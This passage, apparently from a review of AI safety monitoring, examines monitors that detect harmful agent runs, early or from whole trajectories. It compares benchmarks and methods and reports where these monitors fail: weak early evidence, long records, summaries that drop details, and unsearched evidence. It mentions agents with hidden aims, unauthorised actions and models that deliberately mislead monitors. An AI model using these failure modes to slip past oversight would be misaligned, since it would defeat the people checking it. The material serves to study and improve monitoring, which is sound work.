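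## How early a harmful run can be recognised

In the shared-folder case, a monitor that detects the danger of the public link at step 22 has to act at that step. An alarm at step 2 would leave twenty steps in which someone could read the record, ask the employee who needs the folder, or move the price file back.

Early alarms can be worthwhile even when the evidence is weak, because harm often costs far more than an interruption. Let p be the probability that a run will end in harm, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of stopping a harmless run. Stopping the run is better than letting it continue unchecked if

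p × H > (1 − p) × C

If a disclosure is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, stopping a run is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. Early steps can therefore be useful to a monitor without proving harm, as long as they slightly raise its estimate of that probability in the runs that would end in harm. Several experiments have tested how much early steps reveal about whether a run will be harmful.

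### Predicting harm from the preparation

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict an unethical act from the steps that lead up to it. Its 1,000 runs cover academia, contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. The runs come in pairs that share a situation and a task, but one run in each pair also pursues a hidden aim. The researchers cut each harmful run just before its first openly unethical step.

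In one example, a professor wants consistent grading in a course with more than 300 students. Over six steps, the professor writes a grading guide, trains the teaching assistants and sets up a final review that can change any grade. Steps 7 and 8, which the monitor never receives, use that review to raise the grades of chosen students. Only three of 15 models predicted an unethical outcome from the first six steps.

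The benchmark scores a monitor by its F1 after reading a given percentage of the steps before the cut. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged runs that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the runs are harmful, so a monitor that flags every run has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. One very small model scored exactly that in all five subjects. The table shows averages over the subjects.

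| Who or what judged the runs | All steps before the cut | First 40% of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.907 | not reported |
| GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the runs | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | not reported |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.796 | 0.266 |
| A probe of Llama 3.3's internal states | 0.774 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.789 |
| Three guard models | 0.175–0.261 | 0.040–0.150 |

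When shown all the preparatory steps, the better models clearly beat the policy of flagging everything, and people did better still. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded annotators who scored below 0.3. The guard models scored low because they flagged very few harmful runs. One of them scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on complete runs, so it could recognise an openly unethical act but not the preparation for it.

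Letting a model reason before it answered usually made it worse. Qwen3-30B scored 0.588 with reasoning and 0.796 without it. The researchers examined the harmful runs that the Qwen3 reasoning models missed and found that the models often trusted anything that looked like a formal procedure, or judged each step by itself.

The 40% column is the closest test of a first-step monitor, since 40% of the six steps in the grading example is about two. Gemma3-27B had a recall of 86% when it saw all the preparatory steps. On the 40% prefixes its F1 was 0.258, which implies a recall of about 15% to 17% if at least half of its alarms were correct. Every openly available model with an F1 above 0.667 on the full preparation had a similar drop on the short prefixes.

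The early steps may contain evidence of harm even when a monitor's F1 is low, because F1 depends on where the monitor sets its alarm threshold. A monitor with an F1 near zero has flagged almost none of the harmful runs, but it might still have given them slightly higher suspicion scores than the harmless ones. AUROC would show that difference, while F1 does not.

The two GPT results are harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini's performance barely declined with fewer steps, but that may be because it wrote the runs and recognises its own way of preparing for a hidden aim. GPT-4o did much better with fewer steps, even though removing steps cannot add evidence. The paper's main text also ranks the probe among the best performers at every prefix length, which contradicts the detailed results. The short-prefix test needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

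Even with the full preparation, no monitor met the researchers' modest standard for practical use. They assumed that 8% of runs are harmful, and required a monitor to miss at most a quarter of those and to be right in at least 70% of its alarms. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the harmful runs. Gemma3-27B missed 14%, but only 35% of its alarms would be correct. The 8% is the share of chatbot users' requests that are malicious, and a company's own agents may turn harmful much less often. If 1% of runs were harmful, only about 6% of Gemma's alarms would be correct.

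### The distance between violation and alarm

Recall counts a harmful run as caught whether the monitor flags it early or late. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compares a monitor that flags a harmful run at step 8, when someone can still intervene, with one that flags it at step 48, when the alarm helps only investigators.

The researchers generated 9,429 runs of coding agents from 127 patterns of real incidents. In each harmful run they marked the divergence step, where the agent first departs from its authorised task. They then measured timing in three ways:

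- The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm comes at the divergence step or within the next three steps.
- The intervention gap is the average number of steps from divergence to alarm, and is negative if alarms tend to come before the divergence.
- Tokens saved is the share of the run's text, from the divergence onwards, that the alarm stops the agent from carrying out. It leaves out alarms that come before the divergence.

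The table gives results for 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs built from incident patterns that the researchers had not used to develop the monitors.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Average gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| Text patterns, with an AI judge for unclear steps | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | −2.7 |
| AI judge (GPT-4.1-mini) on every step | 95% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |

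The fixed patterns raised the alarm an average of five steps before the violation, but they matched ordinary code, so they also flagged 78% of the harmless runs. Their early intervention rate was no better than the 0.24 expected from an alarm at a random step.

The AI judge caught 103 of the 108 harmful runs, 92 of them within the permitted window. It typically raised the alarm at the divergence step, so it was good at recognising violations as the agent proposed them but not at predicting them. That is early enough to prevent the harm, because the judge reads each action before it runs. An alarm one to three steps later may come too late. In the shared-folder case, for example, an alarm at step 24 would count as early even though the prices had been public since step 22.

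At the 8.1% rate of harmful runs in the researchers' larger test set, 1,000 runs would include 81 harmful ones. The judge would catch about 77 of these and raise about 51 false alarms, so 60% of its alarms would be correct. Only 9% of the fixed patterns' alarms would be correct, hardly better than the 8.1% expected from flagging runs at random.

Felicia and colleagues also tested the judge on a larger set of 1,278 runs, where its timing was worse overall. The early intervention rate fell from 0.71 in runs of three to eight steps to 0.47 in runs of 15 to 20. It was 0.68 when the divergence came in the first quarter of a run and 0.49 when it came in the last, so early violations were easier to catch on time. This supports early inspection, but only for runs that go wrong early. Giving the judge the five previous steps as context raised the rate from 0.52 to 0.59, but giving it the whole history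 raised it only to 0.55.

### Estimating the chance of a later violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori, whose memoryless judge caught 20 of 38 harmful runs, also built a monitor meant to predict violations. It can usually classify an action without an AI model. After each step, it records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool the agent has used, and whether the agent's actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these records into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, reading an internal file and then writing to a file puts the run at mild.

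The monitor treats these levels as states in an absorbing Markov chain, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The "violated" state is absorbing, meaning the process can never leave it, because a sent email can't be taken back. The table shows the probabilities estimated from 285 runs.

| Level now | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
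|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 0% | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0% | 0% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

Suppose an agent is at mild. It can reach a violation within two steps by jumping there at once, by staying at mild and then jumping, or by rising to elevated and then jumping. The total probability is

0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

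Continuing in the same way gives about 46% within five steps. An agent at the safe level has about a 27% chance within five steps, but the table gives that figure for every run at that level. If a run is at the safe level after its first step, we cannot use the chain to tell whether it is one of the 27%.

In the chain, the level never falls and every level leads towards the last one, so any agent that ran forever would eventually commit a violation. Real agents finish their tasks and stop, so the monitor uses the five-step probabilities instead.

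Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain to each of four types of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 harmful runs (94.7%) and flagged 4 of 34 harmless ones (11.8%). Its alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, and each check took less than a microsecond.

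Task type alone could explain this result. In the full dataset, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. The test set kept roughly the same proportions, so it should contain about 36 harmful and 4 harmless runs of these two types. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before its first step would therefore catch about 36 of the 38 harmful runs and flag about 4 of the 34 harmless ones, which matches the monitor's results. The rule would give earlier warning than the monitor, but it would make agents unusable for those tasks.

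The labels add to this problem because they record which tools the agent used and how sensitive its files were, but not what it sent. If an agent reads customer records and emails a properly anonymised summary, the rules can still count this as a violation. This may be why every communication run ended in a violation.

In the shared-folder case, the run would be rated mild or higher at step 2, when the agent moves the internal file. If the monitor treated the job as a communication task, it would raise the alarm twenty steps before the public link. It would also raise the alarm in every harmless run that includes such a move.

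### A running estimate of risk

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the five hand-made levels with a summary learned by a neural network. It introduces the method with an example much like the shared-folder case.

The network keeps a list of numbers that describes the run so far. When the agent proposes an action, the network uses this list, the latest observation and the action to predict what the list will be after the action runs. It then computes two scores from the predicted list, the action and the task's instructions. One estimates whether this action is hazardous, and the other whether the run is heading towards a hazard. The monitor averages recent values of the second score so that several weak signs can add up. It then lets the action pass, holds it or blocks it. The list never grows, so the monitor doesn't have to reread the history, and a check takes about 25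 milliseconds on average.

The researchers trained the second score by giving the network a target value for each step. The target is 1 at the hazardous step and the step just before it, about 0.51 two steps before, about 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at any earlier step.

The monitor was trained on runs from Dhodapkar and Pishori and tested on other runs from the same collection. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the harmful runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and stopped 3.7% of the harmless ones. These percentages match 26 of 27 harmful runs and one of 27 harmless runs. With so few runs, the true share of early interventions could plausibly lie between about 82% and 99%.

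A small, fast monitor can anticipate most violations in this collection, but it may do so partly by recognising risky types of task rather than by tracking how harm develops. Task type is still linked to harm in the collection, and the network receives the task's instructions. The monitor's warnings also came 3.6 steps ahead on average, although its training targets marked risk only three steps ahead. Some alarms must therefore have come at steps where the target was zero, which would happen if the network were responding partly to the type of task.

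One of the paper's examples also raises doubts about what counts as a hazard. An agent must replace a software package that has a known security flaw. The step labelled hazardous is an ordinary request to pypi.org, the public index of Python packages, so the run may not have been harmful. The monitor also gave no early warning, since its risk score was 0.007 just before that step and 0.92 at it.

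Lin and colleagues then applied the same monitor to three other collections, which contain mostly immediate hazards. In ASSE-Security, which covers data leaks, stolen credentials and planted instructions, the monitor intervened at some point in 77.2% of harmful runs but early in only 34.8%. The low early rate is not necessarily a failure, because a good monitor should wait for a harmful action that comes without preparation. An earlier alarm may be a false alarm in a run that later happened to turn harmful.

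### The price of early warning

Felicia and colleagues would therefore not credit most of the alarms that Lin and colleagues count as successes. An alarm before the violation counts as a prediction only if the steps so far make harm more likely. Testing this requires harmless runs that begin similarly, as in the matched pairs described earlier.

Lin and colleagues also showed the trade-off clearly by removing parts of their monitor. The table compares four versions on ASSE-Security.

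| Version of the monitor | Harmful runs stopped before the hazard | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Without training on risk labels | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| Complete | 34.8% | 9.8% |
| Without the running summary | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Without training to predict what happens next | 63.0% | 92.0% |

The last two versions stopped almost twice as many harmful runs early as the complete monitor did, but they also stopped most harmless runs, which makes the monitor with the most early stops the worst in the table.

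A user's request alone can also set off an alarm, as in the earlier case study from *Agent Safety From Within*. A patient asked an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant using recent health feedback. The monitor's risk score was 0.81 at the request, fell to 0.63 after the feedback arrived, and rose to 0.90 when the agent proposed new settings without authorisation.

The paper works through only two runs and doesn't measure how often such early readings occur in runs where the agent later refuses. In its other example, a guard model called AgentDoG gave a score of 1.00 when the user had only asked for their latest note about a budget. The run later became harmful because of an instruction inside the note, and nothing in the user's request hinted at it.

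One possible remedy is a threshold that starts lenient and tightens as the run goes on, which earlier work by the same researchers used for a model's reasoning. With a threshold of 0.85, the monitor would have let the implant request pass and still stopped the settings change. But that value is easy to choose once the scores are known, so a developer would have to choose the threshold using other runs and then test how many harmless runs it stops.

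Tests of agents themselves face a similar problem. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests an agent on runs cut off both when the risk first appears and just before the agent would act on it. It also checks whether the agent could fulfil the request safely, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

The calculation at the start of this section, which justified stopping a run at a 1% chance of harm, assumed that nobody would check the run again. A monitor that keeps reading can wait for better evidence. Suppose later checks would stop 95% of harmful runs in time. Stopping now then prevents only the remaining 5% of the expected harm, so it is worthwhile only if

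p × 0.05 × H > (1 − p) × C

If the losses are the same as before, p now has to exceed about 17% to justify stopping the run. Early stops are therefore most valuable where later checks are unreliable or people need time to respond. A monitor can also respond to a weak sign by asking the user a question, which is less disruptive than stopping the run and so makes sense at a lower probability.

### How constructed runs distort early evidence

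In all these tests, AI models wrote the runs or acted in simulated settings, which can make early signs easier to find than in real use. The models that wrote the harmful runs for *PreAct-Bench* and *StepShield* knew from the start that the runs would turn harmful. *PreAct-Bench* replaced phrases that showed this knowledge, such as "framed as", with neutral wording, but subtler traces may remain.

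An agent with a hidden aim can also use its early steps to prepare, but there may be no preparation when the harm is accidental, as in Anthropic's near miss after a failed upload. A monitor that is good at detecting planned harm could therefore miss nearly every accident until the harmful action itself.

Other design choices make early signs harder to find. The instructions for *PreAct-Bench* required every preparatory step to look ethical by itself, but some real users state a harmful purpose in their first message. The researchers also tested four of the monitors on DecomposedHarm, the collection of divided tasks described earlier, and all four scored higher there. Each run in *PreAct-Bench* consists of five to ten short written descriptions of steps, whereas a real agent's log includes file contents and tool results. These may reveal more about the agent's purpose, but they also give the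 monitor much more irrelevant text to read.

Constructed runs also can't show when harm usually begins in real agents' runs. Felicia and colleagues picked each run's length at random from 3 to 20 steps and then placed the divergence at random between the second step and the second-to-last. With this procedure, a monitor that read the first two steps would reach the violation in about 19% of harmful runs, and one that read the first five would reach it in about 54%. Those percentages result from the random choice of length and placement, not from how real agents behave.

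The choice of harmless runs can matter even more than the choice of harmful ones. The AI judge that flagged 5.6% of harmless runs in the main *StepShield* test flagged 36.4% in the larger set, while its recall fell from 95% to 62%. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference in false alarms to the templates used to generate the larger set, which produced harmless runs that were unusually hard for the judge. If 8.1% of runs were harmful, about 13% of the judge's alarms would be correct at the larger set's rates, compared with 60% at the main test's rates. Developers can check which false positive rate is closer to their own by running the judge on ordinary runs from their logs. Measuring how early harm becomes visible is much harder, because it requires real harmful runs, and most developers will have very few.

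## Monitors that read the whole trajectory

A monitor that reads a run to its end doesn't have to predict harm from the steps that prepare for it. In the shared-folder case, the record of all 22 steps shows the agent both moving the price file and requesting a public link, so the monitor only has to connect the two. Developers can design such monitors in several ways, which differ in how much text the monitor reads at once and what it remembers from earlier steps.

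### One reading of the complete record

In the simplest design, an AI model receives the user's request, every action and every result as one long text, and returns a single verdict. This design can detect omissions, which a check of individual actions cannot. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, counts an agent's failure to revoke temporary access as a violation. No single step breaks that rule, and the agent could still comply until the run ends.

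The paper tests monitors on ATBench-Pro, a collection of 1,000 generated runs that average 49 tool calls and 57,500 tokens (units of text usually a little shorter than a word). Runs in the older collections it lists average between 1.5 and 7 tool calls. The paper reports accuracy and F1, which we can use to estimate recall and false positive rates. A guard that flagged almost nothing was right about 59.9% of the runs, so roughly 400 of the 1,000 must be harmful.

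| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 98% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 | 62% | 3% |
| StepGuard-4B | 61% | 29% |
| AgentDoG2 4B | 57% | 4% |
| StepSafe-4B | 8% | 3% |

GPT-6.1-Sol caught nearly every harmful run but also flagged most of the harmless ones. The small AgentDoG2 model rarely raised a false alarm but missed more than 40% of the harmful runs. It may have had an advantage, because the same method generated its training runs and the test runs, although from separate source material. Two large general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, balanced catching harmful runs with avoiding false alarms better than any of the specialised guards in the table.

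A monitor that sees the whole record can also miss evidence because the record is long. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models become less accurate as their input grows and as the relevant part moves towards the middle. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of agent runs from 2 to 64 turns. When a monitor lacked the information it needed, its accuracy stayed at about 50% at every length. When the monitor also received a second record for comparison and a rule to apply, the effect of length depended on the model. Two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short runs but barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-run results predicted this. A developer whose agents work for hours therefore has to test a monitor on records of that length.

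Reading time is a smaller problem if the monitor reads the record only once. AgentDoG-Jev, a variant from the same laboratory, returns its verdict in a single pass without writing an explanation. One version took 0.06 seconds on runs averaging about 4,000 tokens and 1.46 seconds on ATBench-Pro, whose runs are about 15 times as long. If it reread the history before each of 49 tool calls, the total could reach about 36 seconds per run. The trade-off for this speed is false alarms. The version with the highest F1 score on these long runs flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

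### Naming the step that went wrong

If a monitor gives only a verdict on a run of 57,500 tokens, a reviewer has to search tens of thousands of words to find the problem, so it helps if the monitor also identifies the step that caused it. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on runs in which the agent causes harm through its own mistakes, without an attacker. In one example, an agent that is supposed to reschedule a meeting doesn't check the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person. The collection has 596 runs, averaging 24 steps each.

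Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score for judging complete runs. Its results on the 536 synthetic runs correspond to catching 350 of 400 harmful runs (87.5% recall) and flagging 33 of 136 harmless ones (24%). The models then had to name each risky step and choose its type of mistake from a list of twelve. Strict-F1 is an F1 score that counts an answer only if both the step and the type are right. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the main comparison, scored 36.7 out of 100, compared with 73.2 for trained people.

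Choosing the type accounts for much of that gap. When only the step had to be right, the best models scored nearly 60 and people scored about 90. Even this scoring is lenient, because a named step counts as correct if it is within three steps of the labelled one. In a 24-step run, a step picked at random would be that close to a given risky step about 27% of the time. A reviewer should therefore treat the step a monitor names as a place to start reading.

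Wang and colleagues also cut off each harmful run just after its first risky action and compared these prefixes with harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell from 87.5% to about 40%, and its false positive rate fell from 24% to 6.5%. The prefixes still included the risky action but left out everything after it, including the consequences and any later mistakes. Harmful runs in the collection contain 2.3 risky steps on average, so a monitor that reads the whole run often has another chance to detect one.

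### Windows and running summaries

If a record is too long to read at once, the monitor can divide it into windows and score each separately. With ten-step windows, the shared-folder run splits into steps 1–10, 11–20, and 21–22. The move is in the first window and the link is in the last, so no window contains both.

Overlapping windows help only if they are long enough. Windows of 30 steps that start every ten steps would put any two actions up to 20 steps apart together in at least one window. The monitor would then read most steps three times and could still miss a pair of actions 40 steps apart. Each additional window also adds a chance of a false alarm.

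A monitor can keep a running summary to carry information across windows without rereading them. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes a version in which the monitor reads the user's request, its own summary so far and the next excerpt, then updates the summary and scores the agent's behaviour up to that point. The monitor reads each step once, so the compute it uses grows in proportion to the length of the run.

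The monitor's summary can omit details that become important only later. After step 2, it might state that the agent has collected the project material in the shared folder. That is accurate but omits the unannounced prices, so the monitor would have no reason to object to the link at step 22. A summary that listed every sensitive file and its current location would let the monitor connect the link to the prices, but the developer would have to ask for that list in advance, which requires some idea of what could go wrong.

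### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can also carry evidence forward as a single number. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, starts with a score of S₀ = 0 and updates it after every step:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + evidence at step t)

The monitor raises the alarm when S reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and every step contributes 0.4. S is 2.8 after seven steps and 3.2 after eight, so this monitor raises the alarm at step 8, while one that compares each step with the threshold separately never does. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) argues for adding scores instead of averaging them. Averaging would fail in this example because the average would still be 0.4 after 800 steps.

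The numbers have a precise meaning if the evidence is a log-likelihood ratio, as in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the rule to a model's reasoning. For a safety monitor, the evidence from a step would be

evidence = ln [P(step in a harmful run) / P(step in a harmless run)]

A value of 0.4 means that the step is about 1.5 times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones. Eight such steps, if independent, are together about 25 times as likely in a harmful run, which exceeds the factor of about 20 required by a threshold of 3.

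Harmless steps have to lower the score, because otherwise every long run would eventually reach the threshold. Suppose that 60% of the steps in harmful runs read an internal file, compared with 40% in harmless runs. Each file read adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, to the score, and every other step subtracts the same amount. The score then changes by an average of −0.08 per step in a harmless run, which keeps it near zero, and by +0.08 per step in a harmful run.

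With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off after an average of about 30 steps in a harmful run and about 330 in a harmless one. If the other steps subtracted nothing, a harmless run would reach the threshold after an average of only 20 steps. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but delay the alarm in harmful runs.

*SafeDream* (2026) applies the rule to attacks spread over a conversation and gets the same effect by subtracting the average score of harmless conversations at every turn. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses the rule to detect agents that drift slowly off course. Each step of a slow drift is predictable from the steps just before it, so a score based only on recent steps never crosses its threshold. The rule detects the drift because it adds up small shifts in the same direction.

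The rule works less well when the steps are not independent. If an agent reads ten internal files for an authorised audit, the monitor has one piece of evidence, but the rule would count it ten times. The score can also lose early evidence. In the shared-folder case, moving the price file might add 0.4 at step 2, but the routine work that follows would return the score to zero long before step 22. CUSUM is much better suited to detecting many small signs of the same kind than to detecting two distant actions that are harmful only in combination.

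### A score that learns to rise

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to accumulate information across the agent's steps. A separate AI model, the observer, reads the agent's run, and the system compares the observer's internal activations at each step with a small set of learned patterns. One pattern corresponds to web searches returning irrelevant pages and the agent continuing as if they were useful. Of the steps that matched this pattern most strongly, 96.7% came from harmful runs. The network combines the comparison with the change since the previous step, updates a running state, and estimates the probability that the whole run will prove harmful.

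The training data has labels only for whole runs, so the researchers had to decide what the score should be at each step. For a harmless run, training pushes the score down at every step. For a harmful run, it puts little pressure on the early steps and more on the later ones, since the early steps may contain no evidence. A further penalty applies to harmful runs if a later score does not exceed an earlier one by a set margin:

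penalty = max(0, margin − later score + earlier score)

With a margin of 0.5, an early score of 0.2 and a later score of 0.4 would incur a penalty of 0.3. If the later score were 0.7 or more, the penalty would be zero.

Li and colleagues measure how well monitors' risk scores separate harmful from harmless runs before the runs end, on a scale where 50 is chance. On ATBench, a collection of fairly short runs, TRACES scored 82.2 and the best competing monitor scored 62.9. In one run, an agent added to business contact data, then used access tokens and account information, and finally created a checkout session without the user's confirmation. The risk score rose sharply at step 6 of 10, several steps before the checkout.

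Monitors that separated harmful runs from harmless ones well did not always catch the harmful ones early. The same version caught 93.9% of the harmful ATBench runs when it had the complete record, but only 47.5% before the run ended. It also flagged about 28% of the harmless runs, based on its published accuracy and recall.

TRACES showed the same trade-off between early warnings and false alarms as *DreamGuard*. When the researchers labeled every step of a harmful run "harmful", a version of the system warned early in 86.9% of harmful runs instead of 41.4%, but the precision of those early alarms fell from 75.9% to 56.6%. A similar trade-off seems to have occurred when they trained the system on ATBench and tested it on other collections. Early warnings became more frequent, but on ASSE-Safety accuracy fell from 81.6% to 69.3% and early separation from 76.9 to 62.7.

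### Learning when to continue, ask or stop

StepSafe, the monitor built by Gu and colleagues, also reads the history before each action, but its training rewards decisions instead of risk scores. The reward depends on where the action falls relative to the signal step, the boundary step and the last preventable step. In the version of the shared-folder case where the agent promises access at step 18, creates the link at step 22 and emails it at step 23, the rewards would be as follows.

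| Steps | Continue | Ask the user | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–17, before any signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 18–21, signal visible | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 22, the rule is about to be broken | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 23, last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The monitor gives several answers to the same prefix, and training compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. For example, if the monitor gives four answers at step 18, it might ask a question once, stop once and continue twice. Asking has a reward of 1 and the other three rewards average −0.5, so asking gets an advantage of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Stopping gets about 0.83 and continuing about −1.17. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because it compares only answers to the same prefix, a mistake at step 23 cannot count against a correct decision at step 5, as it would if one reward covered the whole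 run.

Most steps are harmless, so a monitor could earn a good average reward by almost always letting the agent continue. The researchers prevent this by giving harmless steps and steps that need intervention equal total weight. When the same kind of false alarm recurs, the monitor also writes a rule that explains when such an action is acceptable. The rule is kept only if it clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the known violations used to test it.

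These rules mattered most for telling similar runs apart. Across 327 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless run on the same task, the monitor judged both runs correctly 68.2% of the time before this part of the training and 75.5% after. The untrained model was right about both in only 36.4% of pairs, and most of its errors came from flagging both runs.

Gu and colleagues summarise their results with Youden's J:

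J = recall + share of harmless runs never flagged − 1

The score is recall minus the false positive rate, the same difference that the total variation distance limits. The paper multiplies it by 100, so a monitor that flags at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Across 4,033 runs from five collections, the smaller StepSafe model scored 53.0, with a recall of 73% and a false positive rate of 20%. StepGuard, the best earlier openly available monitor, scored 46.2. AgentDoG, an older whole-trajectory guard, scored only 34.8 because it flagged 58.7% of harmless runs. The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.6.

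The timing of interventions also improved. In a test on harmful runs with at least one action before the last preventable step, StepSafe first intervened at that step or one step earlier in 59.1% of cases. It intervened more than one step earlier in 19.5%, and too late or never in 21.3%.

Four of the five collections contain short runs, averaging fewer than ten messages, and the fifth, AgentHarm, tests requests that are harmful from the start. On the long runs of ATBench-Pro, StepSafe caught only about 30 of roughly 400 harmful runs (see the first table in this section). Length may not be the only reason, because that test required a verdict on a completed run, while StepSafe was trained to judge the next action. StepSafe also reads a bounded view of the history, so it may miss some of the evidence in a long run. Whatever the reason, a J of 53 on short runs is a poor guide to performance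 on runs with 50 tool calls.

### Step checks and whole-run checks compared

*AgentDoG2* includes a whole-trajectory guard and a step-level guard, AgentDoG-Step, built on the same base models. AgentDoG-Step reads the history before each action. Its training data includes groups of runs that start the same way, but in one run the agent takes a harmful action, and in the others it refuses or finds a safe way to finish the task. The 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG-Step correctly judged an average of 94.7% of steps across three datasets. Its whole-trajectory counterpart correctly judged an average of 80.6% of runs across three other datasets.

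These figures don't show that checking steps works better, because the tests used different material and judging one action is a different task from judging a run. Most steps are also harmless, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. On *StepShield*, one of the three collections, a monitor that allowed every action would have been right 96% of the time.

False alarms are the clearest difference in practice, because they accumulate over a step-level monitor's many checks. At a false positive rate of 1% per step, with independent errors, the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm is

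1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% for 20 steps, and 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% for 200 steps

AgentDoG-Step's scores on *StepShield* correspond to catching 106 of 108 harmful steps and flagging 30 of 2,562 harmless ones, or about 1.2%. If errors were independent, that rate would trigger an alarm in about 44% of harmless runs with 49 actions. The true figure may be lower because errors tend to cluster, for instance when a task involves many unusual but legitimate commands. The whole-trajectory guard of the same size flagged about 4% of harmless runs of that length, though it missed far more of the harmful ones.

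*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) avoids this accumulation by combining a run's step scores into one score and using completed runs to set a threshold for it. The threshold controls an error rate for whole runs, however many steps they have. This works only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and the combined score isn't complete until the run ends.

A step-level alarm can also be less disruptive than a whole-run alarm. If the system only returns a refusal to the agent, as Claude Code's does, a false alarm may mean one retried action. Alarms on 44% of runs would be far too many if a person had to investigate each one.

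### Searching back through the record

A monitor can keep the record outside its input and look up the parts it needs. This avoids rereading every step whenever something looks odd, which is wasteful if only two or three steps matter. At step 22 of the shared-folder case, the monitor would check what the folder contains by searching for earlier actions that mention it, finding the move at step 2, and opening the file. These few lookups would connect the link with the prices regardless of how many steps separated them.

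Sanayei and colleagues built SAURON, a system that works this way, although it checks whether an agent completed its task properly rather than whether the run was harmful. The system starts from a list of criteria, such as requiring the total in a report to match the data the agent retrieved. An investigating model searches broadly to locate relevant events, then narrowly to read specific values. In one example, it found a saved total of $1,147 where the retrieved account data showed $1,832.48.

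The investigator must cite a source for every claim. The system checks exact values by mechanical comparison. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning cannot influence it. The system rejects any claim its source doesn't support and gives the investigator the reason. A verdict counts only if accepted claims support it. It comes with a list of that evidence, which would also help a human reviewer decide about an alarm.

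The researchers inserted faults into recorded runs and paired each faulty run with a clean version, which gave 637 pairs. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. It outperformed competing systems even when they received the entire record. In another test, on 100 personal-assistant runs with a median of 20 tool calls, it scored an F1 of 0.96 against 0.92 for the strongest competitor, while reading less than half as much text. It cost about $3 per run, which is reasonable for checking important work but expensive for a company with millions of runs.

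These results probably overstate what a safety monitor could achieve with the same method. The personal-assistant runs came with an average of 26 criteria each, which told the system what to look for. Nobody would have written a criterion in advance forbidding a public link to a project folder with unannounced prices. SAURON also counts a criterion as failed if the search budget runs out. In a safety monitor, that rule would raise an alarm for every unfinished search, while counting the criterion as met would let the run pass.

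*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a judge that must make its own list of violations that could apply to the task, working through a set of harm categories before it looks at any evidence. It then chooses which recorded steps to inspect and cites the steps that support each finding. It must also check anything it comes across that it did not plan for. However, it can still miss a violation if it doesn't look for the relevant evidence. For example, a judge that never checks what the shared folder contains would miss the disclosure, even with access to the whole record.

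### The agent's reasoning and the monitor's

A whole-trajectory monitor can also read the agent's chain of thought. In the shared-folder case, the reasoning before step 22 might mention that the folder also holds the price file, and then the monitor would not need to trace the file back to step 2. But the reasoning might mention only the summary, because the agent had forgotten about the prices.

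In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two properties that make chain-of-thought reasoning useful: whether a person can follow it, and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They found that several leading models scored highly on both when solving difficult problems. They present this as a measure of ordinary behaviour and recommend separate tests for models that deliberately mislead a monitor.

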